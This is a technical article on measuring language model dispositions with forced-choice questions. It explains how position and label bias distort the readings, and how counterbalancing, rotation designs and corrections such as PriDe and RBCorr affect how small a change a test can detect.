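# Counterbalanced forced-choice tests of language model dispositions and how small a change they can detect

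## What a forced-choice test reads and what distorts it

A forced-choice test asks a language model a question and requires it to pick from a fixed set of answers. Researchers use these tests to measure dispositions, meaning a model's stable tendencies to choose or behave in certain ways, such as accepting shutdown, favouring one value over another, or avoiding risk. The format is popular because the answer is a single letter, which a short program can score. However, the letter depends on more than the content of the options.

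In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used items of this kind to measure attitudes to risk in twelve models. In one item, the model is told to choose between two annual investment portfolios and reply only with A or B. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 10%. Option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", and the next token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces is its answer.

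A cautious chooser takes A and a bolder one takes B. The evaluator learns very little from one such item, but the answers to many menus with different returns and risks show how much extra return it takes for a model to choose a riskier option. Buchanan and Foster found that all the models they tested were risk averse by this measure, some much more than others.

### Picks and probabilities

A forced-choice readout is the number a tester computes from the answers. The tester can ask the same question many times and count the picks, or record the probability the model gives to each label, here the letters A and B, as it answers.

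Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.72 and B a probability of 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over tokens that are neither answer. The odds of A against B are 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.39. Equal probabilities give log-odds of zero, and swapping the two figures gives −1.39, so the sign shows the direction of the leaning and the size shows its strength. Log-odds also make changes near 0% or 100% easier to see than percentages do. A move from 98% to 99% raises the log-odds by 0.70, while a move from 50% to 60% raises them by 0.41.

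A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The log-odds of A against B are the difference between their two logits, divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster point out that this rule is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of human choice. Economists have to infer the strength of a person's preference from many decisions, but they can calculate a model's directly from its logits if its weights are public.

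Sampled picks give a noisy estimate of the same log-odds. If the model above picks A in 32 of 40 draws, the estimate is again 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.4. If it picks A in all 40, the estimate is infinite and shows only that the leaning is strong. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely token, so repeated draws show which label is ahead but not by how much.

Testers sample anyway, mostly because they have to. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, that companies offering models over the internet rarely expose label probabilities. Sampling also suits models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Label probabilities taken straight after the question miss that reasoning, and probabilities taken after the reasoning depend on what the model happened to write that time.

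### Why there is no answer key to help

A tester can detect that a model favours the letter A on a quiz because its accuracy is higher when the correct answer is at A than when it is elsewhere. Disposition items don't allow this check. In the GYROval items, both options are legitimate courses of action, so neither is correct, and a model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side. If 70% of its choices fall on one side and that side was always labelled A, the tester can't tell from the answers whether the model favours that side or just the letter A.

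The habit can take two forms. Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as first or last, whatever the option contains. Label bias, which some papers call token bias, is a preference for a letter or word, such as A, wherever it appears. In an ordinary prompt A comes first and B second, so a preference for the first option and a preference for A have the same effect.

A bias toward one answer letter distorts disposition items most because the preferences they measure tend to be weak. Suppose a model's preference for the cautious portfolio adds 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing it, and the letter A adds another 0.5 regardless of content. With the cautious portfolio at A, the log-odds of A are 0.7, and the model picks A 67% of the time. When the portfolios are swapped, the preference favors B, so the log-odds of A fall to 0.3, but the model still picks A 57% of the time. A tester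 would therefore report a cautious model from the first order alone and a bold one from the second alone. On a quiz question where the model knows the answer and its preference for that answer is 4, the same letter bias moves the log-odds of a correct answer to 4.5 or 3.5, and the model is right at least 97% of the time in either order.

Buchanan and Foster saw this pattern in their portfolios, where moving an option within the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it but mostly left the ranking of the options unchanged. This instability affected the model's choices only when the model was close to indifferent. Good disposition items tend to produce this near-indifference, since a question with an obvious answer would reveal little about values.

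### The place or the letter

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to tell the two biases apart. It tested 20 models from an earlier generation, including the Llama and Falcon families and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The tests mainly used MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Moving every correct answer to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving every correct answer to D lowered it to 41.2%. On this evidence, a tester could have made Llama-30B look better or far worse than gpt-3.5-turbo just by moving the correct answers.

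To find out whether models favoured certain letters or certain positions, the researchers measured accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. A model that favours no letter scores near zero, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 5.5 points. They then shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option and A the third. Every letter now appeared in every position, so the imbalance should have shrunk if position was causing it, but the score only fell to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out the text of its chosen option, the score fell to 1.0. Across all 20 models, removing the letters cut the score by 6.4 points on average.

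Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was the main cause of the imbalance, and that position bias also existed but varied irregularly by model and task. This fits most of their models, but in two versions of Llama 2 the imbalance grew slightly after the option letters were removed. Removing the letters also forced the researchers to score most models differently, by the likelihood of each option's full text. For those models, the prompt and the scoring method changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the letters.

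Two simple remedies did little. Warning gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order left it at 6.1, and asking it to think step by step brought it only to 4.5. Zheng and colleagues also proposed PriDe, a correction that estimates the bias from a small share of the questions. None of these models is current, so their results may not hold for newer ones, but the same method still applies: varying an option's position and letter separately before attributing the bias to either.

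### Newer models, and whether reasoning helps

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran some 14,000 MMLU questions four times each, with the correct answer at A, then B, then C, then D. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They measured the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and with and without five solved examples in the prompt.

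Gap in accuracy between best and worst position, in percentage points, from Li and colleagues:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
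| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that both size and reasoning reduce the bias, but the evidence for reasoning is stronger. Without examples, reasoning shrank the gap in six of the eight models, and a DeepSeek-V3.2 variant trained to reason at length before every answer did better than the standard version. But GPT-5.2 did not improve, the standard DeepSeek-V3.2 got slightly worse, and with five examples GPT-5.2's gap widened from 2.2 points to 8.1. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but when models answer directly, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 has a wider gap than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. This matters for testing dispositions because reading label probabilities usually requires making the model answer directly.

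The gap also varies with the language of the questions, so a result in English may not hold in another language. On translated questions, again with reasoning, the gap for GPT-5.2 rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese, and the gap for Qwen3-32B rose from 2.9 in English to 29.5 in Arabic.

These questions test knowledge, and a model that knows most of the answers will give them despite a bias that would decide a close choice between two values. A gap of two or three points on MMLU could therefore accompany a much larger effect on a disposition item. Li and colleagues also kept the letters in alphabetical order throughout, so their figures combine position bias with label bias.

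Other work from 2026 suggests that reasoning does not fully remove position bias when the task is a judgement. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare original machine learning research designs with altered ones. Many models picked the original in one order but not in the other. Even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several reported less confidence and wrote longer reasoning when the original came second. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on value dilemmas and found that it mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 39% of items without reasoning and 22% with it. A tester should probably expect less bias from a reasoning model, but should still measure it.

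### The survey problem

By 2023, researchers had begun giving language models opinion and value surveys written for people and inferring from the answers whose views a model represents. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this practice on 43 models with 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They measured the probability each model gave to each answer label, then repeated each question with the answers in different orders, using every possible order where feasible.

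All the models were biased towards the letter A, the small ones most strongly. For GPT-2, reversing "male" and "female" in the question about sex could change the apparent population from one with far too many women to one with far too many men. The researchers also shuffled letters and positions independently in models with public weights. The letter A tended to have a stronger effect than first position, which agrees with Zheng and colleagues. Using less conspicuous letters, such as R, S and N, reduced label bias somewhat but increased position bias, so choosing labels carefully does not make a test safe from bias.

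The larger finding was that base models, which have had no training in following instructions, gave answers close to an even split on every question once their answers were averaged over the different orders. This included questions on which the American population is lopsided. The averaged answers of models with instruction training varied more from question to question but were still nearer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the human figures, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

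Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in opinion and value surveys with thousands of questions, so it is not limited to census forms, where an even split may be the most sensible answer because a model has no sex or health insurance. Models seemed to agree most with whichever groups had the most evenly divided opinions. Earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues had found base models closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. These groups' answers were also the nearest to an even split in those surveys, so the models could have appeared to lean politically without having any leaning.

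A balanced score could reflect position bias rather than indifference, since a model that always answers A will score as balanced once a tester averages over both orders. The direction of the bias varies between models, so no single correction will fit them all. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale on survey questions moved the average response of a small model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model tended to choose later options.

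Anyone who runs such a test or judges its result therefore needs to check whether the procedure has removed the bias toward particular answer positions and letters, and whether the remaining preference follows the disposition in question or only the wording of the items. They also need to know how small a change in the disposition the test could have detected. This last check is easy to skip when a developer reports that a new version of a model behaves like the old one, but a test too insensitive to detect a change would lead to the same report.

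## Presenting each item in balanced orders and labels

Testers cancel the effect of a preference for a position or letter by asking each item more than once with the options rearranged. In the portfolio example, the log-odds of A were 0.7 when A was the cautious portfolio and 0.3 when A was the bold one. The letter added 0.5 to both figures, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect. Half the difference, 0.2, is the model's preference for the cautious portfolio, and half the sum, 0.5, is its preference for the letter A.

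An orientation is one arrangement of an item's options and labels. Counterbalancing means presenting the item in enough orientations that position and label favour neither option, then combining the answers.

### The algebra for two options

The target, x, is the option of interest, and y is the other option. The calculation uses three quantities, all in log-odds. The content preference d is how strongly the model favours x over y, regardless of x's position or letter. The position preference p is the advantage an option gets from coming first, and the label preference t is the advantage it gets from being labelled A. Any of the three can be negative.

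In an ordinary prompt the first option carries the letter A. With x first, the log-odds of A over B are L1 = d + p + t. With y first, the content preference counts against A, so the log-odds are L2 = −d + p + t. Subtracting and halving gives the content preference:

d = (L1 − L2) / 2

Adding the two results and halving the sum gives p + t, the combined bias. These two orientations can't separate p from t, but a tester doesn't need to separate them to measure d.

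To find out whether the place or the letter is responsible, the tester adds two orientations in which the first option is labeled B and the second A. For these, the tester records the log-odds of B over A, so every figure still compares the first option with the second. The table shows all four orientations for a model with d = 0.4, p = 0.3 and t = 0.9.

| Orientation | First option | Second option | Log-odds of first over second | Value | Probability of the target |
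|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, as A | y, as B | L1 = d + p + t | 1.6 | 0.832 |
| 2 | y, as A | x, as B | L2 = −d + p + t | 0.8 | 0.310 |
| 3 | x, as B | y, as A | L3 = d + p − t | −0.2 | 0.450 |
| 4 | y, as B | x, as A | L4 = −d + p − t | −1.0 | 0.731 |

Three combinations of the four values recover the three quantities:

d = (L1 − L2 + L3 − L4) / 4

p = (L1 + L2 + L3 + L4) / 4

t = (L1 + L2 − L3 − L4) / 4

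With the values in the table, the first line is (1.6 − 0.8 − 0.2 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.4, and the other two give 0.3 and 0.9. This model has a modest preference for the target and a much stronger one for the letter A.

When the tester reads label probabilities, each orientation takes one run, so using four orientations instead of two doubles the number of runs. When the tester samples answers, four orientations need not take more runs, since ten draws in each of four give about the same precision for d as twenty in each of two. One drawback of using four orientations is that some list the labels in the order B, A, which looks odd. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters on MMLU questions, the accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo dropped from 67.2% to 63.9%, so the unusual layout may have made the questions harder to answer.

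Stating clearly which label stands for which option may help. The prompts in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), a study of how the order of two questions affects the answers, open every turn with a short legend matching each label to its option. The researchers also converted each letter's probability back to the probability of the option it stood for before pooling any results. Skipping this conversion is an easy mistake, and it makes the test measure preference for letters instead of content.

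### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

Many testers average how often the model chooses the target in the two orders, rather than averaging the target's log-odds. In the example, the average rate is (0.832 + 0.310) / 2 = 0.571. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.4, which converts to a probability of 0.599.

The gap arises because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep near 50% and flat near 0% and 100%. Without bias, a preference of 0.4 raises the target's probability from 0.500 to 0.599, about 10 percentage points. The combined bias of 1.2 moves the model to flatter parts of the curve, where the same preference raises the probability by only about 6 points in one order (from 0.769 to 0.832) and 8 points in the other (from 0.231 to 0.310).

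This matters most when a tester compares two versions of a model. Suppose both versions have a content preference of 0.4, but the combined bias has grown from 1.2 in the old version to 4 in the new one. The averaged log-odds stay at 0.4, but the averaged probability falls from 0.571 to 0.507, so a tester who uses the probability would report that the preference has almost vanished.

Zheng and colleagues averaged a model's probabilities over different orders and found the result much flatter than the model's original answers. They suggest that averaging works like pooling several experts, which moderates confidence. The shape of the curve alone would produce some of this flattening.

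The averaged probability is still the right figure for some purposes. If users will list the options in random order, it gives the share of cases in which the model will choose the target. Near-certain answers can also dominate averaged log-odds. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than the whole range of ordinary preferences in many tests, and a tester working from sampled picks could not detect that difference. If the model picks the same option in all 40 draws, testers usually add one half to both counts. That gives log-odds of about 4.4 instead of infinity, but the exact figure depends on the number of draws.

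Using temperature-zero picks loses the most information. The model in the example would pick A in all four orientations, so the target would win exactly half the time and the results would not show the preference of 0.4.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, ran a small pilot on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They gave it 32 invented cases, each with a yes-or-no question that had a correct answer. They asked each question once with A meaning yes and once with A meaning no, and took the more likely letter as the model's answer. In the plainest condition, the model switched between yes and no when the order changed in 27 of the 32 cases, and 37 of its 64 answers were correct.

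That 58% combines five cases the model answered correctly in both orders with 27 in which the letter or position decided its answer. Each of the 27 inconsistent cases contributes exactly one correct answer, and the other five contribute ten in total. The score therefore doesn't show weak competence across all the cases. A current model would do far better on such questions.

### When the biases do not simply add

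The algebra assumes that the biases add to the content preference in log-odds and are the same size in every orientation of an item, though they may differ between items.

Zheng and colleagues make the same assumption in a different form. They treat the probability of a label as the model's bias towards that label times its belief in the option's content, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling cancels in the ratio of A's probability to B's, and taking the logarithm turns the multiplication into the addition used above. They also assume that neither the bias nor the belief changes when the options move. They assume this to make the derivation tractable and do not test it directly.

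One of their results suggests that the bias is only roughly additive. PriDe, their correction that takes less compute, applies one average bias to most of the questions, and it mainly changed answers that the model had given with low confidence. Averaging over reordered options also changed confident answers, and sometimes promoted the option the model had ranked last. If the bias were additive and similar across questions, the two methods should have changed much the same answers. However, the models were from 2023, and the difference could also come from additive biases that vary between questions, which the algebra allows.

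Balancing does not fully remove an interaction, meaning a bias whose size depends on which option benefits from it. Suppose d is 0.4 as before, but the combined advantage of the first place and the letter A is 1.2 for x and only 0.6 for y. Then L1 is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 and L2 is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. The formula gives a content preference of 0.7, which is too high by half the difference between the two biases. If there were no content preference, it would still give 0.3.

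The tester could not detect the problem from these two figures, because a model with a real preference of 0.7 and a constant bias of 0.9 would also produce 1.6 and 0.2. Adding the other two orientations does not distinguish the two cases either, because in every arrangement an extra advantage that x has when it comes first looks the same as a preference for x. The tester has to change the options themselves, for example by matching their length, and check whether the preference remains.

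The four orientations can reveal one way the assumption fails. The content preference is (L1 − L2) / 2 when the labels run A, B and (L3 − L4) / 2 when they run B, A, and the assumption requires these to be equal. If the B, A layout confused the model and halved its preference from 0.4 to 0.2, the combined estimate of 0.3 would match neither layout. In that case the tester should report the two preferences separately or use only the A, B layout.

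A bias measured in one question format may not apply in another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, tested the effect of option order in several formats. Most of the order effects it found were in GPT-5 mini. When that model restated its view in its own words, the order shifted its answers by 15.8 percentage points towards the option listed first. The order shifted them towards the last option by 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions and by 12.9 points in forced choices. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. Because the order effect varies by format, a tester who changes the format has to balance the order again.

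Balancing also doesn't remove the effects of conditions that the tester didn't vary. When Won and colleagues repeated their full procedure with the value dilemmas translated into English, the choice profiles of eight models moved by an average of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare two versions of a model, testers need to use the same language, prompt and set of orders for both.

### Swapping every item or randomising the order

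A method that needs fewer queries is to show each item only once and choose the order by coin toss. The bias then helps the target on some items and hurts it on others, so it should roughly cancel over many items.

If a coin toss decides the order of each of 100 items, a typical split is 55 to 45. A combined bias of 1.2 then shifts the average log-odds of the target by 0.12, nearly a third of a true preference of 0.4. The tester can prevent this by assigning exactly half the items to each order, but the bias then cancels exactly only if it is the same for every item. Presenting each item in both orders requires the bias to be constant only within the item, and also shows which answers change with the order.

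With 200 questions, a tester can present 100 items in both orders or 200 items in one randomly assigned order each. The 200 items give a better estimate of a model's average preference over all items of that type when preferences vary between items by more than the size of the bias. If the tester is instead comparing two versions of a model on the same items, the variation between items mostly cancels, and presenting each item in both orders is safer.

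Swapping the order also seems to be a better use of money than repeating it. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared the two at equal cost, with language models acting as judges. Spreading the samples over different orders raised the models' agreement scores slightly, from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. Repeating the same order reduces the noise in a model's answers but not its order bias.

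In the main run of their value test, GYROval, Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order because a pilot with both orders had found no substantial effect. However, their records no longer show which models or how many items the pilot used, so nobody can tell how large an order effect it could have missed. The permutations in their statistics shuffle the rankings of the models, not the order of the options, to estimate how much agreement would arise by chance.

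The fixed order matters because the two sides of each value scale do not appear equally often in each position. An automatic check of the wording identified the option representing the scored side, such as secular rather than sacred, in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them. The second option was also slightly longer on average and more often hedged.

Suppose a model has no cultural leaning but favours the second option by 0.5 in log-odds. It would pick that option 62% of the time, and if the remaining items follow the same pattern, its score would be about 0.60. The twenty models in the study scored between 0.55 and 0.84, so a preference for the second option could account for a noticeable part of some scores.

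Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for the option in second place would add a constant amount to a model's score. Their main finding, that the ranking of the models stays similar across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, does not rule this out, because a constant preference would raise the model's score in all of those conditions and make the ranking look more stable.

Most of the models answered each item 30 times at temperature zero, where the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time. Asking each item once in each order would have taken only two runs. The researchers plan to re-run some of the models in both orders.

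### More than two options

With k options there are k! possible orders, which is 6 for three options, 24 for four and 120 for five. Instead of using them all, testers usually rotate the list, moving the first option to the end until every option has been in every position once, which takes only k orders. Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of k orders worked about as well, as long as each option was paired with each label exactly once.

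Presentations needed for each item:

| Options | Cyclic rotation | Every rotation with every rotation of the labels | Every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 120 |

The same algebra applies when the tester averages the logarithm of each option's probability over the rotations. Each option receives every place and label bias once, so the biases add the same amount to each average. The difference between two averages is therefore the content preference between those two options.

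Simple rotation does not balance which options appear next to each other. With four options, option 1 comes immediately before option 2 in three of the four orders and never immediately before option 3. If the model judges an option partly by comparison with the one above it, some of that effect remains. The orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2 avoid this problem without adding any orders. Each option occupies each place once and comes immediately before every other option once.

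When options form a scale, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", testers present them forwards and backwards instead of rotating them, because rotation would put the middle of the scale at the top of the list. This balances the two ends but leaves the middle option in the middle, so it does not correct for a preference for the middle position.

### A verdict that depended on option order

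*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) shows how much order can matter even in a large test. Han trained a version of Qwen3.8-27B further for style and safety, then tested it on KoBBQ, a set of three-option questions about Korean social stereotypes. Half of the questions give too little information to identify anyone, so the correct choice is the option meaning "unknown". Han set a pass mark in advance of 93% "unknown" answers on these ambiguous questions.

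Han ran all 8,139 ambiguous questions under ten random assignments of option order and changed nothing else. The share of "unknown" answers ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%. The model passed under two of the assignments and failed under eight, so Han reports the result as sensitive to format and does not claim a pass.

The results varied little between assignments, with a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. The choice of questions would add about 0.28 points of uncertainty even if every question were independent, and many share a template. The ten assignments showed that a result this close to the pass mark was not secure. With 100 questions of this kind instead of 8,139, the standard deviation between random assignments would be about 1.5 points.

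To find the cause, Han ran a separate sample of 1,402 ambiguous questions in all three rotations. The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first, 95.4% when it came second and 95.2% when it came third. On 7.8% of the questions, whether the model abstained or named someone depended only on position. Even so, using a single rotation gave an average that was off by only 0.21 points. A single rotation is accurate enough for an average over thousands of questions, but not for examining individual answers or applying a strict threshold.

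### Turning replies into picks

Models sometimes refuse, return a blank reply, or hedge with a phrase such as "both are reasonable". The parser, the program that extracts the answer, must not record these replies as letters. If it records A whenever it cannot read a reply, it will record A in both orders. This can make a model that has not answered seem to choose A regardless of which option has that label.

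Han found two faults in the parser, neither of which raised an error message. The parser counted replies such as "AB" or a lone full stop as the first option. It also failed to recognise a letter attached directly to Korean text, so it discarded 146 replies that named an option, out of 416 it marked unreadable. The safest rule is to accept a reply only if it gives exactly one label as its answer, keep the raw text of all other replies, and read a sample by hand in every language tested.

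Refusals need their own category. In the English run of GYROval, 1.8% of the replies were neither A nor B, mostly blank or unreadable text, and Didenko and colleagues left them out. When they instead filled the gaps with each item's most common answer, the rankings agreed about as well. That result depends on how many replies are missing and why.

A missing reply in one order unbalances its item. Suppose each of 100 items gives log-odds for the target of 1.6 in one order and −0.8 in the other, but 20 items have no usable reply in the second order. Averaging the remaining values gives 0.53 instead of 0.4. The tester should therefore drop those 20 items from the first order too. Han did this in the rotation test, removing 104 questions that lacked a readable reply in at least one position.

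Dropping items can bias the results, because the missing ones are rarely typical. When Han recovered the text of 148 unreadable replies to ambiguous questions, the model had chosen a person in 42 of them, and 34 of those choices matched the stereotype. The share of unreadable replies was 1.8% for the main model but 7.2% and 9.3% for two others that Han trained the same way from different random starting points. Testers who compare two versions should report this share for each version and each orientation, and compare the versions only on items that both answered in full.

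A refusal can be even harder to detect from label probabilities. If A has a probability of 0.02 and B has 0.01, the log-odds are 0.69, the same as for 0.60 and 0.30, although in the first case the model was almost certainly about to write something else. Alpay and Alpay checked that the most likely token overall was A or B, and it was for all 384 distinct prompts. Recording the combined probability of the two labels in every orientation is an equally easy check.

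## Estimating the bias when full balancing is not possible

Balancing takes two runs per item when there are two options and five when there are five. That can be too many when each item is a long simulated task, and balancing is impossible when the tester has only old answers collected in one order. Several methods instead estimate the model's bias once and remove it from every answer.

A tester who samples each item many times can avoid estimating the bias by dividing the samples between the option orders, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* did with its opinion surveys. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) reduces computation by storing the model's processing of the question and reusing it for every order.

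### PriDe: a prior from a few items

PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues proposed, presents a small random share of the items, often 5%, in every rotation and the rest only once. For each item in the small share, the tester averages the logarithm of each label's probability over the rotations. Every option has carried every label once, so the content adds the same amount to each average, and any remaining difference is bias. Rescaling gives the prior, meaning the probability the model would give each label if the content didn't matter:

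prior(label) ∝ exp(average of log P(label) over the rotations)

The tester averages these priors over the small share of items, then divides the result out of the answers to all the others:

corrected P(option) ∝ P(its label) / prior(its label)

Suppose that on an estimation item the model gives A a probability of 0.80 when A is the target and 0.60 when B is. The odds of A are then 4 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is 2.45, so the prior is 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. The bias in log-odds is 0.90, which is also half the sum of the log-odds of A in the two orientations.

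If the other estimation items show a similar bias, the tester can present a new item once, with the target at A. The model gives A a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3. Dividing by the estimated bias of 2.45 leaves odds of 1.22, which is a probability of 0.55 and a content preference of 0.20 in log-odds. Most of the apparent preference came from the letter or its position.

Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe on 20 models with MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge). On ARC-Challenge, PriDe reduced the spread in accuracy between labels by an average of 5.6 percentage points, using 1.15 times the compute of a single run. Rotating every item reduced it by 8.6 points but used four times the compute. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points with PriDe and 5.7 with full rotation. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, however, PriDe increased the spread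 from 4.1 to 5.7 points.

PriDe needs label probabilities, which gpt-3.5-turbo did not provide, so the researchers estimated them from 100 sampled answers. With these estimates, PriDe reduced the spread on MMLU from 5.5 to 2.8 points.

### When the bias differs between items

PriDe fails if the test items have a different bias from the estimation items. Suppose the new item has the same content preference of 0.20 but a bias of only 0.40. With the target at A, the log-odds of A are 0.60. Subtracting the estimated bias of 0.90 gives −0.30, so the tester reports a preference for the wrong option.

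With the target at B, the same mistake gives +0.70, and the two errors cancel in a set with half the targets at each label. In such a balanced set, the uncorrected log-odds would also average the correct 0.20, so correcting for the prior helps only with individual items and counts of picks.

The bias probably varies between questions and prompts. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that, on survey questions, option order had a smaller effect in two Llama 2 models when the model was more uncertain, with correlations of −0.85 and −0.78. A constant bias in log-odds could explain some of this, because it changes the answers by different amounts on different questions. Li and colleagues found that adding solved examples to the prompt made the bias worse in several models, and they suggest that some of the bias comes from the context.

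Easy questions tend to hide position bias, so an estimate based on a model's picks on them may be too low. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes work by Tamba, who tested four models and found statistically detectable position bias only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

Disposition tests also have few items. Five per cent of MMLU is about 700 questions, but 5% of a 100-item test is five. If the bias varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over five items has a standard error of 0.22, as large as the preference in the example. Using 40 items would reduce the standard error to 0.08, but with two options that takes 140 runs, and balancing every item takes 200.

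### RBCorr: subtracting the average answer

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, proposed a correction that needs no reordering. The tester averages each label's log-probability over a calibration set of about 100 questions and subtracts that average on all other questions:

corrected log P(label) = log P(label) − average log P(label) in the calibration set

Each label must be the right answer equally often in the calibration set, so that the content favours every label about equally. The correction requires label probabilities and an answer key, but no extra runs.

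Bhatt and Ivanova tested RBCorr on 12 open-weight models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, using yes-no questions, entailment questions (whether one sentence follows from another) and MMLU. The largest gain they report in detail was for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on yes-no reading questions, where accuracy rose from 59.0% to 87.9%. The instruction-trained version gained only 2.1 points on the same questions, and both versions changed by less than one point on each of the four MMLU subject groups. In a small comparison on four Llama 2 models, RBCorr and PriDe reduced the bias by similar amounts.

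The corrections rarely worked outside the setting in which they were estimated. The researchers counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. Only 22% of transfers between datasets met that standard, and 10% of transfers between models or between prompts. Zheng and colleagues were more optimistic about moving a PriDe prior between exam subjects, though they advise a new estimate when the subject changes. They did not apply such a strict standard, and PriDe's rotations remove content that RBCorr's averages can retain. Anyone comparing two versions of a model should estimate the bias separately for each.

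### How the correction can erase a preference

Disposition items have no right answers, so the tester has to balance the target's label instead. Suppose the target is at A in a share s of the items, and the content preference d and the bias b are the same throughout. The average log-odds of A are then b + (2s − 1)d. Subtracting this average removes the bias but also part of the preference, and the average preference that remains is:

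4s(1 − s) × d

The correction keeps the whole preference if s is one half but removes all of it if the target is always at A, making the model appear indifferent regardless of what it prefers. With a layout as uneven as GYROval's, where the scored side came first in 12 of the 141 items checked, the correction would leave 31% of the preference.

Changes shrink by the same factor. If the preference fell from 0.8 in the old version to 0.2 in the new one, the corrected figures in that layout would fall from 0.25 to 0.06, and the test could easily miss the difference. Using the old version's averages to correct both versions would keep the change visible, but would mix it with any change in the bias.

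Yes-no questions are harder to balance because "yes" has a fixed meaning, so the tester can't assign it to the other option. Instead, the tester has to write some questions so that "no" expresses the target disposition.

### Prompts without content

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced a way to estimate the bias without test items. The tester replaces the question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", records the label probabilities, and divides the label probabilities for real questions by them. When a model with 175 billion parameters sorted news stories by topic, this raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. The method takes only a few runs, and an unbalanced item set can't distort the estimate.

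However, a model may not treat an empty input as empty. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, where putting "N/A" in both places pushed the model towards "entailment", perhaps because the two texts matched. Bhatt and Ivanova found that calibration with empty inputs lowered the accuracy of the base Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU's social science questions by 14 points, from 69.7%.

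Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, used prompts without content to decide where to place the options. They gave each model 1,000 prompts asking it to choose among random letters and recorded p_i, the share of picks at each position i. They then placed the right answer at position i with probability:

q_i = (1/p_i) / Σ_j (1/p_j)

The correct answer therefore appears most often in the positions the model picks least. A model that chooses by position alone is correct with probability n / Σ_j (1/p_j), where n is the number of options and p_j is the probability that the model picks position j. The paper's theorem states that this probability is exactly 1/n, but the proof shows only that it is at most 1/n, with equality when the model has no position bias. SCOPE also removes the labels and tends to place the most similar wrong option far from the correct one.

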